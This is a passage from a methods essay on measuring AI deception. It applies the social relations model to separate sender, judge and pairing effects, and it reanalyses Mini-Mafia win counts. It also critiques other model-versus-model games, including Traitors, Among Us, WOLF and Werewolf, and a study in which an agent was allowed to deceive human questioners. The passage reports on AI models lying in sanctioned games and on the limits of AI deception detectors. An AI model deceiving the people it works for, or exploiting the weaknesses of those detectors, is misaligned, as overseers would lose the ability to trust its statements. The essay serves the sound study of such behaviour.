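|---|---|
| Overall mean | +2 |
| D's sender effect | +6 |
| A's judge effect | +6 |
| Pairing effect of D with A | +10 |

D now looks like a better liar in general and A like a more gullible judge, although the only unusual result is for D lying to A. The estimated effects of B and C fall by 3 points in both roles because effects are measured from the average. The estimates also include small pairing effects for several ordinary pairs.

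In a larger group, more of the oddity appears in the right pairing effect. With n models, the share is (n² − 3n + 1) ÷ (n(n − 1)), which is 42% for four models and 73% for eight. With eight models, that would be about 18 of the 24 points.

### From effects to variances

The variance of the estimated sender effects overestimates the sender variance, because each effect is estimated from only n − 1 scores, and the pairing effects and noise in those scores don't fully cancel out. The standard estimators subtract this excess.

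Let a be a model's estimated sender effect and b its estimated judge effect. Let g(ij) be what remains of the score for sender i and judge j after subtracting the mean and both effects. Two intermediate quantities compare the two directions of each pair, with every pair counted once:

M₁ = Σ[g(ij) + g(ji)]² ÷ [n(n − 3)]

M₂ = Σ[g(ij) − g(ji)]² ÷ [(n − 1)(n − 2)]

M₁ is large when both directions of a pair depart from expectation the same way, and M₂ when they depart in opposite ways. The estimates are then

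pairing variance, including noise = (M₁ + M₂) ÷ 2

pair covariance = (M₁ − M₂) ÷ 2

sender variance = Σa² ÷ (n − 1) − M₁ ÷ [2(n − 2)] − M₂ ÷ (2n)

judge variance = Σb² ÷ (n − 1) − M₁ ÷ [2(n − 2)] − M₂ ÷ (2n)

sender–judge covariance = Σab ÷ (n − 1) − M₁ ÷ [2(n − 2)] + M₂ ÷ (2n)

With three models, M₁ would require dividing by zero, which is why a round-robin needs at least four members.

These formulas reproduce Kenny's six-person worked example in *Mathematics of the SRM*. The estimated effects in the sender's position have a variance of 1.772, and subtracting the correction of 0.466 leaves 1.306. When Kenny analyses the same data as groups of five or four, the uncorrected variance rises to 1.894 or 2.112, but the corrected variance stays at 1.306.

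Applied to the four models, with and without the odd pair, the formulas give:

| Estimate | No odd pair | One odd pair |
|---|---|---|
| Sender variance | 106.7 | 58.7 |
| Judge variance | 18.7 | −9.3 |
| Pairing variance | 0 | 48.0 |
| Sender–judge covariance | −42.7 | −12.7 |

The pairing variance is correct, since one deviation of 24 points among 12 scores has a mean square of 24² ÷ 12 = 48. But the estimated judge variance is negative, which is impossible for a real variance. The blind spot happened to make the judges' averages more alike, so their estimated effects have a variance of only 8.7, and the correction subtracts 18.

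Negative variance estimates are common when the true variance is small. The formulas also give one, −0.16, for the judge's position in Kenny's six-person data. Judges can still differ when the estimate is negative. In the four-model example their true standard deviation is 4.3 percentage points, but the test is too small to detect it. Kenny says the usual practice is to treat negative estimates as zero, but researchers who average several tests should keep them, because replacing them with zeros pushes the average up.

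A small variance also makes the correlation between the two roles unreliable, because its formula divides by both standard deviations. The result can fall outside the range −1 to 1. Kenny suggests calculating the correlation only when the sender and judge effects each explain at least 10% of the total variance.

### Separating pairing effects from noise

With one score per pair, g is the model's residual term, which combines the pairing effect with noise (Nestler, Lüdtke and Robitzsch, 2026, *Estimating the reliability of round‐robin judgments with social relations confirmatory factor analyses*).

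Noise can make pairing effects look much larger than they are. In the conversation study, each pair talked on three occasions, so Gill and Swartz could estimate the pairing variance (30) separately from the noise variance (146). Pairing effects made up about 10% of the total variance. If each pair had talked only once, Gill and Swartz could have estimated only the sum of the two, about 176, or 57% of the total. A careless reader might then have concluded that pairing effects mattered more than anything else.

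In a deception test, chance alone could easily hide the blind spot in the four-model example. If a judge labels 40 lies from a sender and believes about 60% of them, chance gives the score a variance of 60 × 40 ÷ 40 = 60 square percentage points. That is more than the pairing variance of 48 from the blind spot.

One remedy is to divide each pair's statements into two halves and calculate the leftovers separately for each. A real pairing effect appears in both halves, but the noise in one is unrelated to the noise in the other, so the covariance between the halves, calculated with the same divisors as the variances, estimates the pairing variance. If the leftovers have a variance of 145 in each half and a covariance of 25, the estimated pairing variance is 25, a standard deviation of 5 points, and the other 120 of each half's variance is noise.

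The two halves must contain different messages, preferably on different topics. If the judge labels the same messages twice, any consistent reaction to a particular message will appear in both halves and look like a pairing effect. For example, judge X might reject one of A's lies every time because it contains a date that X finds implausible, without being any better at judging A's other lies.

Testers can also use these variances to estimate how much of a surprising pair's leftover is a pairing effect. With a pairing variance of 25 and a noise variance of 60 in the full score, pairing effects account for 25 ÷ 85, or 29%, of the variance in the leftovers. For a pair with a leftover of 20 points, the best estimate of the pairing effect is therefore about 6 points. Testers can check whether that pair is unusual by running it again on new messages.

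### A model for individual verdicts

The moment formulas work on one score per pair. A mixed logistic model works on the individual verdicts, so it can handle missing verdicts and can separate message effects as well. For message m on topic k, written by sender i and labelled by judge j, a version for lies alone is

logit P(judge believes the message) = μ + Sᵢ + Jⱼ + Pᵢⱼ + Mₘ + Tₖ

Here μ sets the average level of belief, and S, J, P, M and T are the effects of the sender, judge, pair, message and topic. The statistical model treats each kind of effect as normally distributed around zero and estimates its variance. An AI model's sender and judge effects may be correlated, and the two effects of a pair, Pᵢⱼ and Pⱼᵢ, may be too.

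*Dyadic Reciprocity as a Function of Covariates* (Koster, 2020) gives a related model for counts, such as 24 lies believed out of 40. It has one effect shared by both directions of a pair and a separate term for each direction. This is simpler, but it can't represent a negative pair covariance, so it is unsuitable if one AI model in a pair may detect the other's lies better than the reverse.

The logistic model has no separate noise term, because the verdict is still random once its probability is fixed. To express the variances as shares of a total, Koster uses the standard value for this randomness, π²/3, or about 3.29. The judges' share is then the variance of J divided by the sum of all the variances, including the 3.29.

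A small share of the variance can still make a big difference between two monitors over thousands of statements. Suppose the standard deviations are 0.5 for senders, 0.4 for judges, 0.2 for pairs, 0.4 for messages and 0.2 for topics. Judges then account for only 4% of the variance in a single verdict. But if a typical judge believes 60% of lies from a typical sender, a judge one standard deviation more credulous believes 69%, and a judge one standard deviation more suspicious believes 50%.

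To study accuracy as well as belief, testers can include true statements and add a term that depends on whether the statement is true:

logit P(judge believes the message) = μ + Sᵢ + Jⱼ + Pᵢⱼ + Mₘ + Tₖ + x(δ + S′ᵢ + J′ⱼ + P′ᵢⱼ)

where x is ½ for a truth and −½ for a lie. S and J now measure credibility and credulity. S′ and J′ measure detectability and judge ability, because they widen or narrow the gap between how often the judge believes truths and how often it believes lies. P′ is a pairing effect on that gap, and δ is the average gap. The variance of J′ is the one that shows whether AI judges differ in skill.

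Senders may also be more convincing on some topics than others. ten Hove, Jorgensen and van der Ark (2025), in *Interrater Reliability for Interdependent Social Network Data*, extend the social relations model to studies in which several outside raters score every interaction. Topics can take the place of raters in the same framework. In simplified form, the reliability of the differences between senders is

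sender variance ÷ (sender variance + sender-by-topic variance ÷ number of topics)

If the sender variance is 100 and the sender-by-topic variance is 200, reliability is 0.33 with one topic and 0.91 with 20.

Several free programs fit models of this kind. *Methods and Software for the Multilevel Social Relations Model* (Koster, Leckie and colleagues, 2019) gives step-by-step instructions for yes-or-no outcomes, counts and continuous scores. Its data files have one row for each direction of a pair, and the two rows share a pair label. When there is only one yes-or-no answer per direction, its model fixes the pair-level variance at 1, which includes noise. *Dyadic data analysis with amen* (2015) describes an R package that also handles yes-or-no data. *Manipulate and Analyze Round Robin Dyadic Data* (Knight) documents another R package, which estimates the variance components and both reciprocity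 correlations. A deception test with message and topic effects will usually need a more general program for mixed models.

### How much a few models can show

Warner (1980), in *Round robin analysis of variance*, recommends at least eight participants because the significance tests depend on the number of participants, not the number of pairs. If n models are independent draws from a larger population and testers measure their effects perfectly, the 95% confidence interval for the population's standard deviation is:

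| Models | Interval, as a multiple of the estimate |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0.57 to 3.73 |
| 8 | 0.66 to 2.04 |
| 10 | 0.69 to 1.83 |
| 20 | 0.76 to 1.46 |
| 50 | 0.84 to 1.25 |

Noise widens these intervals further.

Comparing two sources of variation is harder still. If ten models serve as both senders and judges, and the two roles are uncorrelated, the estimated standard deviation among senders must be about twice that among judges for the difference to be statistically significant. In Bond and DePaulo's data on people, credibility varied 2.3 times as much as credulity. If the same were true of AI models, a test of ten models would detect the difference only about 60% of the time, even with no measurement error.

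Estimates of the correlation between roles are also imprecise. Koster and colleagues analysed which of 33 employees asked each other for advice. Their estimate of the correlation between seeking advice and being asked for it was 0.34, with a standard deviation of 0.21. With eight models, an estimate of zero would be compatible with true correlations from about −0.7 to 0.7, even with perfect measurement.

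A more sophisticated method doesn't remove this limit. When Gill and Swartz analysed the conversation study, they estimated the variance in how much people got their partners to talk as 41 with moment formulas and 62 or 76 with Bayesian methods, depending on the assumptions made before seeing the data. The estimates for individual people hardly changed. The most talkative person spoke about 13 or 14 percentage points more than average by every method that estimated individual effects.

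Including several models from the same developer makes the estimates even less reliable, because the social relations model assumes that one member's effects are unrelated to another's. Suppose two developers each supply four models, and the judge effects of models from the same developer have a correlation of 0.8. The variance among the eight models will on average be 66% of the variance among unrelated models. For estimating that variance, the eight are about as informative as three independent models, so the table's interval for eight models would be far too narrow.

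Testers can add developer effects for senders and judges, though these are hard to estimate with only a few developers. They can also record whether the two models in each pair share a developer. Koster's model can include this kind of variable, such as how closely two individuals are related in studies of animals or people. The coefficient for sharing a developer shows whether judges believe models from their own developer more or less often than the sender and judge effects predict. Without this variable, the analysis would count a general effect of sharing a developer as many separate pairing effects.

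## A worked decomposition of the Mini-Mafia results

Costa and Vicente's published win counts show that most of the 35-point gap in accuracy between their best and worst judges comes from the judges themselves, since all of them faced the same opponents over hundreds of games. Deceivers also seem to have differed less than judges, the opposite of the pattern in people, but this result is much less certain because it depends on which models took part and how the results are scored.

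### The game and the tournament

Mini-Mafia is a simplified version of the party game Mafia, with one mafioso, one detective and two villagers. At the start, the detective learns who the mafioso is, and the mafioso kills one villager. The three remaining players discuss for two rounds, speaking in random order with messages of at most 200 characters, and then vote on whom to arrest. The town wins if it arrests the mafioso.

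The mafioso and the detective usually vote for each other, so the surviving villager decides the game. The villager knows only that one of the other two is the mafioso, so a random guess would be right half the time.

Costa and Vicente tested ten models, all from 2025 or earlier. They ranged from three small models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to Claude Opus 4.1, one of Anthropic's strongest at the time. Of the 1,000 possible ways to assign the models to roles, they ran 140, with 100 games each.

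The results are in three tables, one for each role. In each table, all ten models take that role in turn, while one of five models plays both of the other roles. Costa and Vicente call this fixed pair a background. The tables have 50 cells each, 150 in total, but they cover only 140 distinct combinations because the five in which one model plays all three roles appear in every table.

### A formula for who wins

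Costa and Vicente propose that three numbers determine the mafioso's chance of winning, p:

logit(p) = v × (m − d)

Here m is how well the mafioso deceives, d is how well the detective gets the truth across, and v is how strongly the villager responds to the difference, m − d. If the detective is ahead by 1, so that m − d = −1, the mafioso wins 27% of the time when v = 1 and 12% when v = 2.

The formula rests on three axioms:

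- The result depends on m and d only through the difference between them.
- If m and d are equal, each side wins half the time.
- If v is zero, each side also wins half the time.

Many formulas satisfy these axioms, and the product is the simplest. If we write the logit as a power series in v and m − d, the second axiom rules out every term that contains only v, and the third rules out every term that contains only m − d. The first term left is v × (m − d). Costa and Vicente drop the later terms and acknowledge that this approximation breaks down when the gap between mafioso and detective is large.

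The formula was tested by repeatedly fitting it to four-fifths of the combinations and predicting the remaining fifth. The predictions were judged by their Brier score, here the average squared difference between the predicted and actual win rates. Always guessing the average mafia win rate scores 0.0312. The formula's score was 76.6% lower, or about 0.0073, so its typical error was 8.5 percentage points instead of 18. Chance variation over 100 games accounts for about 0.0020 of that score. The other 0.0053 corresponds to an error of about 7 points, which could come from pairing effects, imprecise estimates of the three numbers, or a formula with the wrong form.

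This is a good result for a formula with no term for particular pairs. However, the tournament included none of the 720 combinations, out of 1,000 possible, that have a different model in each role, so the test doesn't show how well the formula predicts those games.

### Splitting the villager table

The variance calculation below is new, but it uses only the published counts. It starts with the table in which the villager varies. The figures are games won by the town out of 100. Each row is a villager and each column a background, both in order of their averages:

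| Villager | GPT-5 Mini | GPT-4.1 Mini | Grok 3 Mini | DeepSeek V3.1 | Mistral 7B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 Mini | 98 | 82 | 92 | 76 | 70 | 83.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 93 | 82 | 78 | 62 | 43 | 71.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 87 | 73 | 75 | 70 | 52 | 71.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 71 | 60 | 65 | 58 | 59 | 62.6 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 69 | 63 | 68 | 49 | 46 | 59.0 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 65 | 56 | 66 | 57 | 45 | 57.8 |
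| Qwen2.5 7B | 64 | 70 | 54 | 50 | 50 | 57.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64 | 63 | 52 | 53 | 48 | 56.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 65 | 63 | 52 | 52 | 46 | 55.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 70 | 54 | 44 | 62 | 42 | 54.4 |
| Background's average | 74.6 | 66.6 | 64.6 | 58.9 | 50.1 | 62.96 |

No cell is empty, so the averages do not need the corrections for missing self-pairings. The first step is to calculate three mean squares, each a sum of squared deviations divided by the number of independent deviations.

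For villagers, the squared differences between the ten averages and 62.96 add up to 818.9. Each average covers five cells, so the mean square is 5 × 818.9 ÷ 9 = 455. For backgrounds, the squared differences add up to 333.3 and each average covers ten cells, which gives 10 × 333.3 ÷ 4 = 833.

The residual is the actual value minus the value predicted from the two averages. Claude Opus 4.1 averages 71.6 and the Mistral background averages 50.1, so the predicted value is 71.6 + 50.1 − 62.96 = 58.7. The actual value is 43, so the residual is −15.7. The squared residuals of all 50 cells add up to 1,564, and dividing by 36 gives 43.5.

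Chance accounts for part of that residual. With 100 games, a win rate of 62% has a chance variance of 62 × 38 ÷ 100, or about 24 square percentage points. The average chance variance over the table is about 22.

Course notes from Purdue University give the standard way to get from mean squares to variances. As in a round-robin, the pairing effects and noise have to come off first:

| Source | Calculation | Variance | Standard deviation (points) |
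|---|---|---|---|
| Villagers | (455 − 43.5) ÷ 5 | 82 | 9.1 |
| Backgrounds | (833 − 43.5) ÷ 10 | 79 | 8.9 |
| Pairing | 43.5 − 22 | 22 | 4.7 |
| Noise | from the win rates | 22 | 4.7 |

Villagers and backgrounds each account for about 40% of the variance, and pairing and noise for about 11% each. The pairing effects are probably real, because chance alone would produce a residual this large less than once in a thousand tries. Chance also explains little of the difference between villagers. Grok 3 Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 are 29 points apart, and chance gives that difference a standard error of only 3 points.

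### Whether deceivers really differ least

The same steps give these standard deviations, in percentage points, for all three tables:

| Role that varies | Models in that role | Backgrounds | Pairing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafioso | 6.5 | 16.9 | 3.8 |
| Villager | 9.1 | 8.9 | 4.7 |
| Detective | 15.9 | 12.2 | 5.3 |

The models differ least as mafiosi, whereas in Bond and DePaulo's data on people, senders' credibility varied by 11.6 points and judges' ability by only 0.8. But the spread among villagers is only 1.4 times the spread among mafiosi, and a test of ten models needs a twofold difference for statistical significance.

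The order also changes with the list of models. Here are the same standard deviations after removing certain models from the role being tested, while keeping all five backgrounds:

| Models tested | Mafiosi | Villagers | Detectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 6.5 | 9.1 | 15.9 |
| Without Grok 3 Mini | 6.7 | 5.8 | 16.4 |
| Without Llama 3.1 8B | 5.8 | 9.3 | 8.9 |
| Without the three smallest | 4.5 | 9.8 | 2.6 |

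Grok 3 Mini accounts for more than half of the variance among villagers, and without it, villagers vary slightly less than mafiosi do. The three small models account for nearly all the variance among detectives. In 69.9% of its games as detective, Llama 3.1 8B never revealed its role, while GPT-5 Mini revealed its role in the first round 99.8% of the time. Much of the spread among detectives therefore reflects whether a model reveals its role at all, which has little to do with how persuasive it is.

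Percentages also understate some of the differences between mafiosi. Against a detective and villager that are both Grok 3 Mini, mafiosi win only 9% of games on average, so a weak mafioso can't do much worse than an average one. The gap in spread between mafiosi and villagers nearly disappears on the logit scale, with the usual correction for scores near 0% and 100%. The standard deviations there are 0.45 for mafiosi, 0.52 for villagers and 0.76 for detectives.

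Even if the gap were secure, it wouldn't directly compare deceivers with judges, because the villager hears from the detective as well as the mafioso. Costa and Vicente found that villagers do well with the simple rule of trusting the first player who claims to be the detective. Real detectives usually claim the role early, while mafiosi wait and then accuse them in return. A villager can follow this rule without noticing anything suspicious in what the mafioso writes. Differences between villagers may therefore reflect how well they reason about the game more than how well they detect lies. One version of the paper reports that human villagers did better than every model and seemed to use this rule, though only 21 games had a human villager.

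Deceivers also have little room to differ in this game. Each mafioso gets two short messages, and nearly all mafiosi respond to an accusation by accusing the detective. Costa and Vicente note that this tests persuasion in an argument, not planning a deception or keeping up a consistent lie over a long conversation. Skilled and unskilled liars might differ much more in a longer game.

The backgrounds are also hard to interpret, because each one uses the same model as both mafioso and detective. In the villager table, the town wins 58.9% of games with the DeepSeek V3.1 background and 66.6% with GPT-4.1 Mini. The two models do about equally well as detectives, averaging 70.8% and 67.8% in the detective table. But DeepSeek is the best mafioso of the ten, winning 39.8% of games, while GPT-4.1 Mini wins 25.2%. The town therefore probably wins less often with the DeepSeek background because DeepSeek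 lies better, though the villager table alone can't show this.

The finding that judges differ is more robust than the finding that they differ more than deceivers do. Without Grok 3 Mini, the standard deviation among villagers is still 5.8 points, far more than chance would produce and several times Bond and DePaulo's estimate for people.

### What the pairing figure contains

The pairing standard deviation of 4.7 points measures how far the table departs from a simple sum of villager and background effects. The formula predicts some departure even if no model has a special weakness, because it multiplies the villager's sensitivity by the gap between mafioso and detective. For example, if two villagers have sensitivities of 1 and 2, the town wins 50% of games with either villager when the mafioso and detective are equally skilled. When the detective is more skilled by 1, the town wins 73%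 with the first villager and 88% with the second. The second villager's lead grows from 0 to 15 points, and an analysis in percentages would record part of that growth as pairing effects.

In practice this explains little of the figure. Fitting the product instead of a sum to the villager table takes the same number of adjustable values and lowers the residual mean square from 43.5 to about 40. After subtracting noise, the unexplained standard deviation is still about 4.3 points.

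Some individual results also conflict with the formula. With the GPT-5 Mini background, the town wins 93 games when Claude Opus 4.1 is the villager and 71 when Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite is. With the Mistral 7B background, the order reverses, to 43 and 59. If both villagers have positive sensitivities, the formula predicts that their town win rates will be on the same side of 50% with any given background. The reversal may be partly due to chance, since 43 and 59 are each less than two standard errors from 50 and there are many pairs in which a reversal could appear. New games between these models would show whether it is real.

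*GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026), in which twelve models played 50 betting games against each other, had similar problems with noise and outliers. It divides the variance in a model's strength from game to game by the variance in overall strength between models. This ratio was 0.62 before removing noise and 0.34 afterwards. Leaving out one very weak model, Llama 3.3 70B, raised it to 0.65, because the remaining models differed less overall. In the villager table, noise also makes up half of the residual. The ratio of pairing variance to villager variance rises from 0.26 to 0.67 without Grok 3 Mini, so whether pairing effects look minor or important depends on that one model.

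The five cells in which one model plays every role show no clear self-pairing effect. After allowing for the villager and background averages, the town wins about 2 points more often when all three players are the same model, with a standard error of 3.3 points, so the true effect could plausibly be from −4 to +9 points. The detective table gives a similar estimate, but in the mafioso table the town wins about 2 points less often. Both estimates have standard errors of about 3 points. One of these cells also contains an unexplained discrepancy. When GPT-5 Mini plays all three roles, the town wins 65 games in the villager table and 72 in the detective table, although these should be the same games.

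When the villager is a copy of the mafioso, it is also a copy of the detective. A villager that trusts its own style would find both equally believable, so its preference might not affect the result. More games with this setup would not make it a good test of self-pairing. To isolate self-pairing, testers would need games in which the villager and mafioso are the same model and the detective is a different one.

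### Prompts, names and speaking order

Changing the prompt may matter as much as changing the models. When Costa and Vicente ran the game with a different prompt, the models' rankings correlated only about 0.5 with the original ones. Chance would reorder some models even under the same prompt, because six of the ten villagers average between 54% and 59%, and each average has a standard error of about 2 points. But chance would rarely move the top three, so it probably doesn't explain the whole drop. Some of the differences between models under the original prompt therefore come from how they respond to its wording.

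A test with another language game found less sensitivity to prompts. *The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind* (2025) describes a game in which models give each other hints, and compares 625 combinations of prompts for each of two Llama models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters. The choice of prompt hardly affected how long games lasted, and model size mattered more. The two results are compatible because a change of prompt that would alter the ranking of six villagers only a few points apart can still leave a large difference between two models.

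Players' names and speaking order, which have nothing to do with skill, also affected who won. Players named Bob won 2.2 percentage points more often than players named Diana, with a standard error of 0.7. Mafiosi won 41.5% of games when they spoke last, compared with 35.4% overall. Detectives gained 7.1 points from speaking last, while villagers gained nothing.

Assuming each player speaks last in a third of games, mafiosi win about 9 percentage points more often when they speak last. That is larger than the standard deviation among the mafiosi, which is 6.5 points. Mini-Mafia randomised names and speaking order, so they favoured no model and their effects are already part of the noise. In a test where the deceiver always spoke last, every model would look more deceptive than it does here.

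## What other model-versus-model deception tests can and cannot separate

Several tests suggest that AI models are improving faster at deceiving than at detecting deception. *The Traitors* (Curvo, 2025) draws this conclusion from games in which GPT-4o lied well but detected lies poorly. *Among Us* (Golechha and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) found that reasoning models stood out as deceivers but not as detectors, and *WOLF* uses the same idea as its guiding hypothesis. A test can support this claim only if it measures a model's sender effect separately from its judge effect, which most published tests can't do. One test that measured players' beliefs directly found the opposite pattern.

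### When one model fills every seat

In Curvo's game, three of the ten players are traitors who know one another, and the seven "faithful" players try to identify them. Each night the traitors eliminate a faithful player, and each day all the players talk and then vote someone out. Curvo ran ten games each with DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o, with the same model playing all ten players in a game. GPT-4o's traitors survived 93% of the time, compared with 33% for the other two models. Its faithful players voted for a traitor only 10% of the time, compared with about 55% for the other two.

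Luck doesn't explain this, since the 45-point gap in voting has a standard error of about 11 points. But the two findings are nearly the same finding, because traitors survive when faithful players vote for someone else. When model A plays against itself, the social relations model gives

success of A's lies = mean + A's sender effect + A's judge effect + A's self-pairing effect

Suppose A's lies to copies of itself succeed 20 points more often than average. A could be 20 points better than average at lying, 20 points easier to fool, or 10 points worse at lying and 30 points easier to fool. Curvo uses one such combined result as evidence for two effects when describing GPT-4o as both a superior deceiver and an unusually vulnerable judge.

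While all three traitors are alive, a faithful player who votes at random picks one at least three times in eight. GPT-4o's 10% is far below that, so its faithful players can't simply have missed the clues. Either they trusted the traitors more than they trusted each other, or they followed accusations that the traitors had started.

Self-play can also create a false trade-off between deceiving and detecting. *Towards Socially Intelligent Multi-Agent Systems* (Mirakhor, 2026) tested 21 models on a text version of the game Among Us, in which crewmates do tasks, impostors secretly kill them, and the survivors meet to vote out suspects. When models played against copies of themselves, those that were better at identifying impostors were worse at surviving as impostors (r = −0.62). But in self-play, a model that is good at detection also faces good detectors when it is the impostor, which makes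 survival harder. If the two skills were unrelated and varied equally across models, and survival depended only on the difference between them, the correlation would be about −0.71.

Using a single model is reasonable when the question isn't about differences between models. Milkowski and Weninger (2026), in *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, ran 1,100 games of Among Us with Llama 3.2 in every seat, 100 for each of 11 combinations of crewmate and impostor numbers. Extra impostors sharply reduced the crew's chances of winning, while longer discussions made almost no difference. Impostors mostly hedged and rarely told outright lies. They deceived more under social pressure, but this didn't reliably help them win. The effect of extra impostors is a reason not to compare ratings from games with different numbers of them.

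### Comparing roles instead of models

Unlike most of these games, *WOLF* collects a verdict on every statement. Each of its 100 games of Werewolf has four villagers, two werewolves, a seer who can learn one player's role each night, and a doctor who can protect one player. After each statement, the speaker privately records whether it was deceptive, and the other players rate how deceptive it seemed. According to the summary figures, werewolves deceived in 31% of their turns. Players' accusations were right about 72% of the time (precision), and players caught about 48% of deceptive statements (recall).

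*WOLF* includes a grid of how much each role suspected each other role. The grid has the layout that a social relations analysis needs, but its rows and columns are roles, and the paper doesn't name the models that played them. It can show that villagers suspected werewolves (46%) less than they suspected the seer (54%), but not which models are good at lying or detecting lies.

The 72% precision is only three percentage points higher than a player would get by calling every statement deceptive, since speakers labelled 69% of all statements deceptive. Players flagged 702 of 1,228 deceptive statements (57%) and 213 of 483 truthful ones (44%), which gives a d' of about 0.33, only slightly above the human average of 0.24.

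Even this figure depends on speakers' own reports of whether they were being deceptive. Villagers, who have little to hide, labelled 71% of their statements deceptive, close to the werewolves' 76%. The score may therefore reflect how readily a model labels its own hedging deceptive as much as how well other players detect its lies. Players flagged 40% of complete inventions and 51% of statements that speakers called truthful, although the accompanying text describes inventions as easier to catch.

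Several of the numbers in *WOLF* also conflict. The 76% for werewolves doesn't fit the 31% in the summary, and the detailed counts give a precision of 77% and a recall of 57%. The paper reports both 324 and 7,320 statements, while its average of 32.4 per game implies 3,240. Its method of collecting a verdict on every statement is worth copying, but its figures are too inconsistent to support conclusions about how well models detect lies.

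### One detector for people and models

In *Hidden in Plain Text*, Kao, Vats and Davis (2026) compared 35 games of Mafia played by GPT-4o with 28 played by people. A single detector, GPT-4-Turbo, read each transcript with the players' roles removed and named the two players it thought were mafia. It got at least one right in 52% of the GPT-4o games and 59% of the human games, compared with 38% and 40% expected from guessing. Kao and colleagues concluded that GPT-4o deceives more effectively than people do.

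The evidence for this is weak. The detector read each game several times, up to the end of day one, day two and so on, for a total of 111 GPT-4o transcripts and 87 human ones. Even if these were all independent, the 6-point gap would have a standard error of 7 points. GPT-4o's games were also much longer, averaging about 270 messages of 110 words each, or nearly 30,000 words, while the human games averaged about 430 words.

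The design doesn't isolate the deceivers either. The detector cited other players' votes and accusations when explaining its choices, so it benefits when the innocent players are good at spotting the mafia. If GPT-4o's innocent players voted badly, they would have given the detector poor clues and partly caused its lower score. With only one detector, the result could also be a pairing effect. GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o come from the same developer, and a different detector might find GPT-4o's mafia easier to spot than human mafia.

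Comparing two judges on the same conversations gives a clearer result. In *RogueAI* (Candussio, Ballarin and colleagues, 2026), people questioned two AI agents, one of which was allowed to deceive them. Over 415 completed games, people picked the deceptive agent 56.6% of the time. A simple rule based on how the agents wrote was right 75.6% of the time, because the deceptive agent gave shorter, vaguer and less helpful answers. Both judges had the same answers to work from, so the 19-point gap is a difference between judges. It may not carry over to a deceiver with a different style.

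### What an Elo rating assumes

Golechha and Garriga-Alonso avoided tying each model to one opponent. They ran 2,054 games of Among Us with five crewmates and two impostors, and filled the seats at random from 18 models. They then gave each model two ratings, one for deception as an impostor and one for detection as a crewmate, using the Elo system from chess. If an impostor has rating Rᵢ and the crewmates' average rating is R꜀, the predicted chance that the impostor wins is

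E = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((R꜀ − Rᵢ) ÷ 400))

After each game, the impostor's rating changes by 32 × (result − E), where the result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and E is the impostor's expected chance of winning. For example, an impostor rated 1600 has a 64% chance of beating crewmates who average 1500, so a win adds about 12 points and a loss takes away about 20.

On the logit scale, the same formula is

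logit(E) = 0.00576 × (Rᵢ − R꜀)

The difference between two Elo ratings is a sender effect minus a judge effect, with no term for the pair. The social relations model, as described in *Additive and multiplicative effects network models* (2018), assigns a separate variance to whatever these two effects leave unexplained, whereas Elo treats it all as chance. In the invented table of odd pairs, Elo would therefore give all three senders about the same rating, which would not show which sender fools which judge.

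Ratings also depend on luck in recent games. When each game can shift a rating by up to 32 points, a model's rating varies with a standard deviation of about 50 points even if its skill never changes, and playing more games does not reduce this variation. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso reduced this problem by averaging over 1,000 random resamplings of their games.

Team size is a bigger problem for their conclusion. If a team is as strong as the average of its members, a model 10 units stronger than the others raises the strength of a pair of impostors by 5 units, but that of a crew of five by only 2. Deception ratings would then be spread 2.5 times as widely as detection ratings, even if models differed equally in both skills.

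Golechha and Garriga-Alonso plotted the two ratings against each other with a line of slope 1, and most reasoning models fell on the side that indicates greater skill at deception. A model that was equally outstanding in both roles would land there too. This distortion is smaller if one perceptive crewmate can persuade the other four. In a separate set of 400 games with only two models, Llama 3.3 70B did better as an impostor and the smaller Phi-4 did better as a crewmate, but two models are too few to establish a trend.

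Winning Among Us also doesn't require much deception or detection. Crewmates can win by finishing their tasks, and impostors can win by killing quickly or by lasting until the 50-step time limit. A model may therefore get a high deception rating by killing efficiently while saying little.

### Tournaments in which models meet each other

Public Werewolf tournaments date back to at least 2024, when *Werewolf Arena* (Bailis, Friedhoff and Chen) set Gemini and GPT models against one another. The French start-up Foaster.ai later ran a true round-robin with seven models (*Round-robin results, role-conditioned Elo, and early behavior signals*). Each pair played ten matches, with one model as both wolves and the other as all four villagers. Each model received a separate rating for each side. Using whole teams of one model avoids the unequal dilution in Golechha and Garriga-Alonso's games, but a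 villager rating then also reflects how well four copies of a model deliberate together.

Rating models separately as wolves and villagers can show differences that a single rating would hide. Foaster.ai rated Gemini 2.5 Pro 1163 as a wolf and 1360 as a villager, and GPT-5-mini 1107 and 1239. The two models are 56 points apart as wolves and 121 apart as villagers. However, with about 30 games per role, each rating is uncertain by at least 60 points, so among the models with published ratings, only GPT-5 has a clear lead, with 1508 as a wolf and 1476 as a villager. Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* shows a Werewolf leaderboard from January 2026 with one "Equilibrium Rating" per model, which can't show whether a model is stronger at deceiving or detecting.

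Foaster.ai also published a grid of results for each combination of villagers and wolves. It describes some patterns as a "rock-paper-scissors" edge, which would be a pairing effect. But each cell has only about five games, so chance alone gives its win rate a standard deviation of about 22 percentage points. If villagers had a 60% chance of winning in all 42 cells, about seven cells would show them winning all five games or at most one. Pairing effects would need a standard deviation of roughly 15 points to stand out from this noise. The grid would be much more informative with 50 games per cell.

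Raw percentages from a round-robin also need the correction for missing self-pairings. When GPT-5 played the wolves, villagers voted out one of their own on about 93% of first days, compared with 60% for the next-best model. But GPT-5's wolves never played against GPT-5's villagers, the best in the tournament. If those villagers were 30 points harder to mislead than average, GPT-5's score would be about 5 points too high, a small part of its lead of about 33 points.

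Mirakhor's study has the most useful design of these game-based tests. It covers over 8,700 games, both between copies of one model and between different models, and includes recent models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. At fixed points in each meeting, the players reported their beliefs about who the impostor was. Mirakhor could therefore compare ratings based on wins with direct measures of deception and detection.

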